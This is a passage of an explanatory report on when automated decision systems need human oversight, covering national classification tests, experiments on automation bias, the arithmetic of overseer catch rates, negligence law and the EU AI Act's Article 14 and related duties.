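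The tests can lead to different results for the same system. For example, software might refuse housing support because an applicant's income exceeds a legal limit. Canada's guide would leave this software outside the directive, because it only applies a clear legal criterion. Germany would permit the automated refusal if a legal provision allowed it. A rule modelled on the insurance laws would require a person to make the refusal, and South Korea would probably require supervision, because eligibility for public services is on its list.

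The insurance rule works best here. The most likely mistake is an outdated income figure, which the applicant can spot but the software cannot. The authority can afford to have officials review only the refusals, and people who are granted support they are entitled to don't need that protection. If there are too many refusals to afford even that, the authority could let applicants correct the figure before a refusal takes effect.

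### Small harms in large numbers

An exemption that makes sense for one decision may be harder to justify across a million. The e-mail provider's filter wrongly sets aside 1,000 genuine messages a day, or 365,000 a year. If each costs its recipient two euros in lost time, the yearly harm is 730,000 euros. Checking every message would cost about 10 million euros a year, so the provider is still right not to. But an engineer who halved the error rate would save customers 365,000 euros a year, several times a typical salary. Large numbers of small harms therefore justify overseeing the system as a whole, even where nobody should review individual decisions.

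Even when the average harm is low, some groups can be harmed more than others. California State University uses software from Turnitin to detect student essays that AI may have written. According to the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), outside studies have found false positives, especially for non-native writers of English and for simple, formulaic essays.

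An error rate that seems tolerable overall can be much higher for one group. Suppose such a detector wrongly flags 1% of a million honest essays, or 10,000. If non-native writers produced a tenth of the essays and received half of the false flags, the detector would flag 5% of their honest work and less than 0.6% of everyone else's. A non-native writer who submits 20 honest essays a year could then expect an average of one false accusation a year. The university sensibly requires a person to review every flagged essay before any disciplinary action, but even students who are cleared have to live through the suspicion.

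### When the use changes

Operators often find new uses for an existing system. The e-mail provider might sell its filter to an employer who uses it to discard unsolicited job applications. The software would be the same, but its mistakes could now keep people from getting a job, and an earlier assessment that it was harmless would be out of date.

Many decisions can depend on one output, as with a risk score used in California's prisons. The California Static Risk Assessment uses a person's age, gender and criminal record to predict whether they will be arrested for a felony within three years of release. According to the California Department of Technology, the prison service uses the score to decide who gets priority for education and training. The prison service also bars people with the highest score from its community re-entry programmes and places them under the strictest parole supervision.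 The score also affects recommendations on penalties for parole violations and on when parole should end.

Staff can override those parole recommendations, but the prison service cannot change an automated score. Someone who disputes it must appeal to the county that reported their criminal record. The appeal may correct a wrong entry, but it does not help someone who has an accurate record and a misleading score. This might be acceptable when the score is used to order a waiting list, but it is much harder to defend when the score alone excludes someone from a programme.

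To catch such changes, the Government of Canada's scope guide requires a new assessment when a department significantly modifies a system, for example by applying it to different people or to another service. Routine maintenance does not count, nor does retraining that leaves the system's functioning largely the same. This distinction is reasonable, but a system that changes slightly at each of 20 retrainings may end up very different without any single change requiring a new assessment. Departments must also review their assessments on a schedule, which protects better against slow change.

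### Who decides that the stakes are low

All these tests depend on whoever applies them, usually the operator, doing so honestly and competently. California has tried such a test on a large scale, with a 2023 law that requires its technology department to list every high-risk automated decision system that state bodies use or plan to use. The law counts a system as high-risk if it assists or replaces human judgement in decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as those about housing, jobs, health care or criminal justice.

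The California Department of Technology sent its first survey to 204 state bodies, and 198 replied. None reported a high-risk system, not even the prison service, which scored most inmates' risk of reoffending, or the unemployment office, which had run the fraud scores of 2020. Jonathan Porat, the state's chief technology officer, told CalMatters that his department relied on what agencies reported and left them to interpret the law.

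The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI in critical infrastructure, called the finding "difficult to reconcile" with the growing use of AI in state agencies. Legislative staff had also estimated that assessing the risks of the state's consequential algorithms would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year, which suggests that such systems do exist, contrary to the finding.

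The second survey, published in June 2026, used the same legal definition and went to 182 bodies. This time the California Department of Technology listed six high-risk systems, in use at three of those bodies. The prison service had three, California State University had two, and the unemployment office had one, a fraud detector. Some of the systems were old. KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026) reports that the prison service had used one of its scoring tools, COMPAS, for at least a decade.

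According to KPBS, the California Department of Technology attributed the higher number to its more thorough evaluation, which included meetings with agencies. But the department describes interviews with agencies that had already reported a high-risk system. It can use such interviews to remove systems that don't belong on the list, but not to find systems that agencies never mentioned. Six bodies did withdraw reports, and most of the withdrawals look right, since they concerned tools such as traffic research software and security cameras whose AI features were switched off.

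A California agency that lists a system as high-risk only has to describe it and its safeguards. A bill that would have barred state employees from basing decisions solely on automated systems failed in May 2026. If agencies overlooked systems when listing them meant a few pages of paperwork, they would have more reason to do so if it meant hiring reviewers.

Operators can also misjudge their systems in good faith. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean for AI* reports that the regulator concluded that many employers who automate recruitment probably rely on solely automated decisions without realising it. An employer may believe that a person chooses whom to hire, when software has already rejected most applicants without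 anyone looking at them.

Canada's scoring tool makes such mistakes more likely. A department that does not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score, so a system looks safer when the department knows less about it. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat could correct this by giving unknown answers the highest score, which would give departments a reason to find out. Departments must publish their results, so outsiders can challenge them. But according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, only projects at level II or above need an expert review, so a system wrongly placed at level I can skip the review that might have caught the mistake.

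South Korea also leaves the initial judgement to the business, which must check in advance whether its AI is high-impact. The business may ask the science ministry to confirm the result, but it has little reason to do so if it suspects the answer will be unwelcome.

Having outsiders classify every system would be slow and expensive, and most exemptions are probably correct. Random checks are much cheaper, but they should include organisations that say they have nothing to report. In California's second survey, 171 bodies said they had no high-risk systems. If a tenth of them had overlooked one, inspecting 20 at random would have had about a 90% chance of finding at least one of these mistakes.

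## Whether the human overseer catches errors

Experiments suggest that a person assigned to check a high-risk system's decisions will often miss its mistakes or overturn its good decisions. Some experts conclude that lawmakers should stop requiring human oversight where it doesn't work, while others conclude that they should write the requirement to make oversight effective.

### Recruiters and lenders with a biased adviser

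For one of the largest tests of human oversight, scientists at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023 (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The professionals chose whom to hire or lend to, some with advice from a biased AI system.

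The applicants were 528 members of the public. They had added up numbers for five minutes, which stood in for job performance, and had received a loan in a game and decided how much to return. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants, described by age, gender, nationality, education, income and an interview score, and earned more if a chosen applicant had done well. A third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "generic" AI system that used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans less so. The rest saw grades from a "fair" system that ignored both. The researchers told users which system they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

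Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans over applicants who were otherwise alike. With the fair system, the preference for women disappeared but the nationality bias remained. With the generic system, the professionals discriminated against women and against Italians. They gave the generic system's grades as much weight as the fair system's, despite the warning.

Even when the system graded one applicant two points higher, the professionals picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, so blind obedience does not explain this result. Most of them would have earned more by always following either system. But a small influence adds up when it is always in the same direction. If a system raised the chance of choosing a man over an equally good woman from 50% to 55%, an employer who made 1,000 such choices would hire about 550 men and 450 women, and no single choice would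 look suspicious.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that overseers overrode the fair system partly to suit their own prejudices. In their data, the professionals' stated preferences also influenced their choices equally whether they used the fair system, the generic one, or no AI, so the AI neither weakened nor strengthened the effect of those prejudices. Removing gender from the system reduced gender bias more than having a person check it did. It also lowered accuracy, with the fair lending model right in 84.5% of cases and the generic one in 91.7%.

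Real overseers may have advantages that the experiment did not provide. The professionals could not meet the applicants and never learned whether their choices had turned out well. In follow-up interviews with 13 of them, participants asked for guidance on when to override a recommendation. They also put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and better information would not change that. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends clear guidelines for overriding, data on each decision-maker's own record, and continuous monitoring of results, because individual reviewers alone cannot prevent discrimination.

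### Mistakes that experts let stand

It is hard to say which of the professionals' hiring choices were mistakes, because there was no agreed right answer. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) describes another experiment, which avoided this problem by giving education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong mark. The researchers randomly varied whether the mark was too harsh or too lenient, and whether it was labelled as given by a human or an AI system. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, more than 1,300 teachers took part, and they were significantly less likely to correct an unfairly harsh mark when they believed AI had given it.

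Since only the label differed, the teachers evidently deferred to the AI label rather than to better marking. A school could therefore try hiding from its reviewers whether a person or an AI gave the mark. The bank could not easily do this, because its analysts know that the filter scores every payment.

Reviewers who defer to a system also put less effort into checking it. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this using language models as reviewers, with the cost of checking stated in their instructions. When the reviewer was told that the drafts had an error rate of 3%, though it was actually 30%, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of briefs. When it was told the true rate, it always looked something up and let no wrong figure through. A language model is a poor stand-in for human psychology, but a busy employee who believes that a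 system is nearly perfect has the same reason to skip the check.

Wrong suggestions from an AI system can make doctors much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's influence on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

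Part of that fall happened only because the radiologists had lost a helpful hint. But wrong advice can also leave people less accurate than they would be with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, whose accuracy fell significantly below its normal level when the AI was wrong. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study with a similar result for physicians who consulted an advanced language model.

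The same article distinguishes errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, from errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the system didn't prompt them. Most of these experiments test for errors of commission, so they provide little evidence about omissions, such as when no analyst reviews a fraud because the bank's filter missed it.

Reviewers can also make good work worse. *Human Review as the AI Bottleneck* (Fuqua, 2026) reports on a Yale trial that assigned more than 500 professionals to language models of different strengths. Stronger models produced better work, but this advantage disappeared once a person reviewed the output. Reviewers often edited the strong models' work back towards the average.

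### Whether people and AI do better together

A single experiment may reflect an odd task or interface, so it helps to combine many. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers in which people worked with generative AI. It reports differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, or about 5 points on a test where scores typically vary by 10 points around the average.

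For someone deciding whether to add an overseer, the more useful comparison is with AI alone, which only 171 of the results allow. In those, people with AI scored 0.35 below whichever of the two did better alone, or 3.5 points on the same test. This benchmark is strict because an organisation doesn't always know in advance whether its staff or its software is better, and because random error in the measurements tends to inflate the higher score. The researchers used AI agents to find and read the papers and checked only small samples themselves, so individual figures may be wrong.

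In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) reviewed 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Much depended on which was better. The combination did 0.46 better than people alone when people outperformed the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people.

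Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one experimental set-up that researchers used for several tasks. The AI detected fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, compared with 55% for people and 69% for the two together. It identified birds with 73% accuracy, compared with 81% for people and 90% for the two together. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves over the machine. If so, human oversight becomes less useful as AI improves, at least for the kinds of error that people and AI both look for.

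The 2026 analysis again found a loss, in newer experiments that were almost entirely different from those in the 2024 review. This largely ended the hope that the losses in the 2024 review were limited to older studies. That hope had some basis, because the review found no overall effect in either direction in the studies from 2022 and 2023, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes.

People lose accuracy by ignoring good advice as well as by following bad advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study of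 hundreds of radiologists in which access to an AI tool did not improve their average performance, although the tool alone outperformed about three-quarters of them.

Explanations are a popular remedy, but the evidence on them is mixed. The 2024 review found that they made no significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI that explained itself, while *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. These findings are compatible, because a persuasive explanation helps when the system is right, which raises the average, but does harm when the system is wrong, which is when a legally required overseer is meant to step in.

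The best evidence for combining people and AI also comes from medicine. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a study of over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases. Groups of people and AI models together were more accurate than groups of either alone, because people and models made different mistakes, which tended to cancel out. An overseer who starts from the AI's answer loses much of this benefit, because they can easily adopt its mistakes.

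### What a weak overseer costs

Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 50 wrong. One overseer catches 80% of the errors. Another catches 20%, about the same share as the inexperienced radiologists corrected. Both also overturn 2% of the 950 correct decisions.

| | No overseer | Catches 80% | Catches 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | 0 | 40 | 10 |
| Errors left standing | 50 | 10 | 40 |
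| Correct decisions overturned | 0 | 19 | 19 |
| Wrong decisions in the end | 50 | 29 | 59 |

The better overseer removes nearly half of the wrong decisions, and the weaker one adds nine. In general, an overseer reduces the number of wrong decisions only if

share of errors caught × number of errors > share of correct decisions overturned × number of correct decisions

If 5% of a system's decisions are wrong, an overseer who catches 80% of the errors can overturn up to 4.2% of the correct decisions before the review does more harm than good. For an overseer who catches 20% of the errors, the limit is only about 1%.

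An inspector could not easily tell the better overseer from the weaker one by counting their overrides. The better overseer overrides the system 59 times and is right 40 times, while the weaker one overrides it 29 times and is right 10 times. A regulator who took the weaker overseer's overrides as proof of independent judgement would approve a review that makes decisions worse, because 19 of the 29 are wrong.

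The weaker overseer can still be worth having when one kind of mistake is more serious than the other. Suppose the system declares 1,000 scans clear but misses 50 tumours, and a missed tumour is ten times as bad as an unnecessary second scan. If each unnecessary scan counts as one unit of harm, the total is 500 units without an overseer, 419 with the weaker one and 119 with the better one. At five minutes each, the 1,000 reviews take 83 hours, so the weaker overseer spends more than eight hours for each tumour found and the better one about two. A hospital would probably pay for either, but it would gain far more by training the weaker overseer to work like the better one.

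### Three ways of involving a person, and how they fail

The number of errors an overseer can correct depends partly on what the system lets a person do. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) classify the possibilities using computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which problems a step-by-step procedure can solve. They treat the AI system as a machine and the human as its "oracle", the field's term for a black box that answers questions the machine cannot work out.

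What matters is how many "real queries" the machine asks. A query is real if the answer can change which results are still possible. Permission to stop the machine does not count. The paper's example is a route planner:

- In *trivial monitoring*, the machine asks no real query. It computes one route, which the driver can take or refuse. Mathematically, the machine computes a total function, meaning that its result doesn't depend on the human at all.
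- In an *endpoint action*, the machine asks one real query at the end and outputs the answer. It offers several routes and the driver picks one. This corresponds to a many-one reduction, in which a machine turns its whole problem into a single question for the oracle.
- In an *involved interaction*, the machine may ask any number of real queries and compute further after each. The driver wants to visit a sibling, and the planner asks when, with whom and with what luggage, then perhaps suggests the train. This is a Turing reduction, in which later questions can depend on earlier answers.

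A machine that can question an oracle repeatedly can solve more problems than one that can question the same oracle only once. Chiodo and colleagues therefore prefer involved interaction, in which the machine can question a person repeatedly. They add that each question reveals something about what the machine is doing, so the person faces several small black boxes instead of one big one and has more chances to notice a mistake.

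The mathematics shows what a person could contribute, but it doesn't predict how well they will do it. The paper points out that a machine could replace 20 yes-or-no questions with one choice from a list of about a million options, which is nearly equivalent in theory, but nobody could read the list. Someone who answers 20 questions per case also gets tired and may answer the last few carelessly. The 2026 analysis provides some experimental support for the approach the paper prefers, since it found better results where people and AI divided the work. That finding is only a correlation, and dividing the work is not quite the same as answering a machine's questions.

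More involved interaction with an AI system also makes it harder to assign blame. If a person refuses a loan after one look at a score, their part in the decision is obvious. After 20 exchanges with the system, it may be impossible to tell which answer or calculation caused the refusal. Chiodo and colleagues consider this trade-off between explanation and responsibility unavoidable, and warn courts against resolving it by blaming the employee closest to the decision.

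The paper sorts failures into five categories and applies them to the April 2019 fire at Notre-Dame, where the automatic detector worked but the human check failed.

| Where the failure lies | Typical problems | At Notre-Dame |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | Biased or wrong outputs, unexpected inputs | The system detected the fire |
| Process and workflow | Too little time or power, unrealistic expectations | A guard had to climb for six minutes to confirm the alarm |
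| Interface between human and machine | Unclear outputs, poor training | The message said "fire" but not exactly where, and the guard climbed to the wrong attic |
| Human | Automation bias, fatigue, lack of courage | The employee on duty rang his manager instead of the fire brigade |
| Outside circumstances | Unreasonable laws, pressure from society | French alarms do not call the brigade automatically, to avoid false callouts |

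The employee was working alone on his third day in the job. The rule that a person must confirm an alarm saves the fire brigade many wasted journeys, but here it delayed the call to the brigade until more than 30 minutes after the first alarm, which let the fire spread.

Human oversight tends to fail in different ways depending on the overseer's role. People who can only watch and stop a system get bored, or doubt they are really allowed to stop it. People who make one final choice depend heavily on how the system presents the case, and nobody corrects them if they misread it. False alarms wear down both groups. In April 2025, AI scanners at the Melbourne Cricket Ground flagged two men carrying guns for a further search, but staff let them in without checking them with a metal detector. Early reports blamed human error, but Chiodo and colleagues suggest the staff were tired and had lost faith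 in a scanner that mostly flagged harmless people.

### Dropping the duty where oversight fails

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms (Green 2021). Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and some demand "meaningful" human input. Green found that all three approaches rely on people to provide oversight that the evidence suggests they cannot provide. He argued that the policies make matters worse by lending legitimacy to flawed algorithms and helping vendors and agencies avoid accountability for the harm.

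In a policy brief on the EU's draft AI Act, Walter (2023) proposed testing human oversight before relying on it. If tests show that oversight fails to prevent harm or adds to it, "then human oversight should not be relied upon".

Green wants to replace individual overseers with what he calls institutional oversight, although a company might take his argument as permission to run its system unsupervised. Under his proposal, an agency would have to justify its use of an algorithm and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without democratic approval. An agency would not use an algorithm that makes many serious errors if its overseer cannot catch them.

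The experiments support removing the reviewer only where the system is clearly better than the reviewer and accurate enough on its own. The system was better at detecting fake hotel reviews, since people lowered the accuracy from 73% to 69%. Whether 73% is good enough depends on what happens to a hotel guest whose honest review the system deletes.

*Counting the Bandages* offers a rule for the second condition. Before an organisation stops reviewing a task, it should decide what error rate it can accept, divide 3 by that rate, and audit about that many randomly chosen decisions without finding an error. For an acceptable rate of 1%, that means 300 clean audits, because if 1% of the decisions were wrong, the chance that all 300 were correct would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. An acceptable rate of one in 10,000 would require 30,000 audits, which few organisations could manage,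 so organisations following the rule would tend to drop review for minor matters and keep some safeguard for serious ones. The rule also assumes that auditors recognise errors, and the result applies only to the kind of task they audited.

Evidence about errors cannot settle whether to drop a duty that exists for other reasons, such as giving a refused applicant a hearing.

### Making the duty work

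The other conclusion is that oversight fails because organisations set it up badly. Gaube and colleagues call oversight effective if it makes harm rarer or less severe, after accounting for any risks the human adds. Chiodo and colleagues cite four conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues proposed in 2024. The overseer must understand the system, have the self-control to act on their own judgement, have the power to intervene, and want what the oversight is meant to achieve. An employer can influence whether an overseer meets each of these conditions.

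Time is the simplest of these to provide. In February 2025 the Financial Times quoted Green on overseers who have tight schedules and many cases (Ford School, 2025). The bank analyst with 36 seconds per payment is in this position. More time probably helps only overseers who have information to check, such as the customer's travel history.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that training include practice on cases where the system is known to be wrong. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who had been warned about AI errors said afterwards that they had noticed some, compared with 81.6% of the others. But noticing that a system makes errors is easier than correcting the right ones, and the warning in the recruitment experiment did not stop anyone from giving weight to biased grades. Experience with a system may not be enough either. The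 Parliament Magazine reports an experiment in which people failed to learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of practice. It also mentions child welfare experts in the UK who did correct an algorithm's wrong advice, perhaps because they had information about the families that the algorithm lacked.

An overseer's authority requires more than the technical ability to override the system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that overriding must not damage the overseer's career, which it will if the employer rewards people for the number of cases they close. The professionals who put their company's interests first would probably not have resisted a biased system that their managers liked. To protect overseers, a company could set a quota for careful checks instead of closed cases, or have someone outside the department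 review the overrides.

It may also help if overseers record their own judgment before they see the machine's answer. Htin suggests in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that a judge could write down reasons for a sentence before seeing a computed risk score, then reconcile the two if they differ. This fits the finding that people and AI do best together when they make different mistakes. The method takes as long as deciding the case without AI, so it suits sentencing much better than card payments.

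None of these measures guarantees that an overseer will catch errors, so the most useful measure may be to test whether they do. An organisation can plant errors among the real cases and count how many the overseer catches. An overseer who catches 40 of 50 planted errors has a true catch rate of roughly 67% to 89%, and one who catches 10 has a rate of roughly 11% to 33%, so even a test this small is enough to distinguish them. The test must also include cases that the system got right, or the overseer could pass by overturning everything. The organisation must remove the planted errors before they affect anyone.

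*Counting the Bandages* warns that tests with planted errors can overstate how many real errors a reviewer would detect. Planted errors may be cruder than real ones, and people tend to miss what they rarely see, so a test in which half the cases are wrong is a poor guide to a job in which one in 100 is. Testers should copy errors the system has made and keep them about as rare as they are in practice, which means spreading the test over weeks. They should also repeat the test, because a result from the first month may not hold in the second year. Judges in Kentucky, for example, first adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back to their old habits.

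### When poor oversight is negligent

Courts could give companies a reason to meet these conditions. Htin, a lawyer who specialises in AI governance, starts from the Learned Hand formula, which American courts use to decide whether someone was negligent. A party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden *B* is smaller than the probability of harm *P* multiplied by the size of the loss *L*:

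*B* < *P* × *L*

The formula gives a clear answer for the 1,000 decisions if one knows what the precaution achieves. Suppose that five more minutes per case would raise an overseer's catch rate from 20% to 80% without more mistaken overrides. The extra time costs 83 hours, or about 3,300 euros at 40 euros an hour, and prevents 30 more errors. If each error does 500 euros of harm, the precaution prevents 15,000 euros of harm, so under the formula an employer who refuses to pay for it is negligent.

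Htin argues that *B* is often undefined. If a hospital uses AI because it detects patterns that no doctor can see, no amount of effort will let a doctor verify the result. A court may then either excuse everyone or judge by hindsight and blame the doctor. Htin would replace the vague duty to oversee with three more specific duties. Deployers would have to design the work around what people can do and train them to handle the system's failures. Developers would have to show that their system is robust, and a court would presume a developer negligent after an unexplained harm unless it had followed a recognised standard for managing risk. Both would have to monitor the system in use and report failures.

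This would move much of the liability from the employee to the companies that can prevent the harm most cheaply. Its weak point is the recognised standard, because a developer could document every step and still sell a system that nobody can oversee. A court would learn more from a test of whether the overseer finds planted errors. A company that had never run such a test could hardly know whether its overseer prevents any harm.

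## How the European Union drew the line

The EU sets duties in advance through two separate laws, whereas a court in a negligence case starts from a harm that has already happened. The AI Act bases the need for human oversight on what a system is for, while Article 22 of the GDPR bases it on whether anyone takes a meaningful part in a decision about a person. A system can fall under both laws, one or neither, so a company must check both.

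### Two routes to high-risk status

Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires human oversight, applies only to high-risk systems. Article 6 sets out two ways a system can be classified as high-risk, and its amended text appears in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*.

Under the first route, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, covered by an EU safety law listed in Annex I, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. Software that sets the dose in an insulin pump would probably qualify. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since narrowed this route. Software that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance does not count as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

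The second route is a list of uses in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Within each area, only the listed uses are high-risk. The entry on credit, for example, includes systems that evaluate whether a person is creditworthy but excludes those that detect financial fraud. The AI Act therefore requires an overseer for software that scores a traveller for a small overdraft, but not for the imaginary bank's fraud filter, which can leave the same traveller stranded without money.

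Whether an AI system counts as high-risk depends on the purpose its provider intends, as shown by the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would stop providers from using small print to avoid this rule. For example, a provider that markets an assistant for every kind of office work, including hiring, could not avoid the high-risk category by excluding hiring in its terms of service.

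A provider also cannot exempt a system from the duty of effective oversight simply by adding "a requirement for human involvement", as the European Commission puts it. A person's presence matters only as evidence that the system's own task is minor. This rule is sensible because human reviewers let many errors through, and without it the cheapest way for a provider to avoid the duty would be to hire someone who reviews the system's output poorly.

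### The four exceptions in Article 6(3)

The European Commission's 2021 proposal made every system on the Annex III list high-risk. In 2022 the Council, which represents the member states, proposed to exempt systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. In 2023 Parliament proposed to count a listed system as high-risk only if it posed a significant risk. A provider who thought its system posed no such risk would have had to notify an authority, which could object within three months. The final Act drops the advance notice and lets providers judge whether their system meets one of four conditions for exemption. The example of the teacher's grades below comes from the Act's preamble, and the others come from the draft guidelines.

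| The system only... | Probably exempt | Probably not exempt |
|---|---|---|
| performs a narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Scoring documents or labelling them "less useful" |
| improves the result of finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed decision | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Finding anomalies in a teacher's grades, which a person then reviews | Working out criteria from old decisions and applying them to a new case |
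| prepares for an assessment | Finding the legal provisions that a benefits official needs | Recommending whether to grant the benefit |

A system needs to meet only one of the four conditions to avoid being classed as high-risk, but the European Commission wants authorities to read them all narrowly. All four describe systems that do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. Unlike Canada's impact levels, which are meant to measure how much harm a bad decision would do, the conditions do not take the size of that harm into account. Software that ranks applicants for two days' work as festival stewards is therefore high-risk, even though a bad ranking would do little harm.

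The exceptions do not apply if the system profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability, health, finances or performance at work. Such an evaluation is a judgement about someone, so it is hard to describe the task as clerical. Grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it may involve no prediction or assessment.

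The people profiled need not be the people the decision is about. In one of the draft's examples, a company uses software to check whether its recruiters depart from past hiring patterns. This use might fall under the third exception, but the company cannot rely on it because the software also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

Providers cannot gain an exemption by splitting a system into harmless-looking parts. Suppose one module extracts qualifications from CVs, a second compares them with the job description, and a third sorts the results. The first might be exempt by itself, but if the modules together influence whom the employer interviews, the European Commission would treat them as a single high-risk system. It applies the same principle to AI agents that work together.

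A provider who relies on an exception must document the reasons before selling the system and register it in an EU database. The Commission had proposed to abolish this registration, but the European Union kept a simpler form of it because it considered registration crucial for market surveillance and public accountability. That decision seems wise, given that California's first survey of its agencies found no high-risk systems. However, a provider who wrongly concludes that a system isn't on the Annex III list at all registers nothing, so outsiders have no entry to challenge.

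### What the overseer must be able to do

Once a system is high-risk, its provider must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under Article 14, the people who oversee it must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
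- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar

None of these requires a person to approve each decision. For most systems, Article 14 comes close to the weak reading of "always under human oversight", but it also requires that the overseer understand the system and be equipped to step in. AESIA infers that a person must be present at some point in the process, and someone who monitors results could meet that requirement.

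The measures must also be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. For the insulin pump, the provider might build in a dose cap and an alarm for implausible blood readings, and tell the clinic how often a doctor should review the patient's records. Software that marks school exams doesn't need an urgent alarm, but a teacher should be able to change a mark before the pupil loses a university place.

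The item on automation bias is the weakest on the list. It requires the provider only to help overseers stay aware of the bias, and a warning did not stop the recruiters in the Italian and German experiment from relying on a biased system. The word "effectively" in the first paragraph of Article 14 is more promising. A regulator could cite it when asking a provider for evidence that overseers catch errors, although the Article does not explicitly require a test.

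### Two people for a biometric match

Remote biometric identification typically means recognising people from a distance by comparing their faces with a database. Under Article 14, a deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The rule does not apply to systems that only check whether someone is who they claim to be, such as a gate that compares a traveller with their passport photo.

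Suppose a stadium may lawfully scan 50,000 spectators for people it has banned, and the system wrongly matches one in 1,000, or 50 people. If one checker wrongly confirms a fifth of these matches, 10 innocent people are turned away. A second checker who makes mistakes at the same rate, independently of the first, would reduce that to two. In practice, the same lookalikes will fool both checkers, so the figure will be between two and 10.

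The requirement for two people does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The exception is broad because police and border guards are among the main users of these systems, and their mistakes can lead to an arrest or a deportation. The argument for it is that a small border post may not have a second officer available at night, but a blanket national exemption would also cover a large, well-staffed police headquarters.

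At least one person must still be involved in the most serious cases. Article 26 forbids police from making a decision with adverse legal effects solely because a system recognised someone in recorded footage, and Article 5 has a similar rule for live footage.

### What the deployer owes

According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, a page of its online guide to the Act, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. The Act does not mention time, but a regulator could reasonably treat it as part of "necessary support". In that case, an employer who gave each overseer 36 seconds per case would have trouble showing compliance.

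Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. Suspending a system is therefore a legal duty in some cases, whereas elsewhere managers only have the power to do it. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. Deployers must also tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them.

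The Act otherwise lets deployers organise oversight as they like. A hospital can share the work among ten doctors or give it to a dedicated team. This flexibility is useful, but it lets an employer appoint an overseer whose manager has targets that depend on the system.

### No exception for speed

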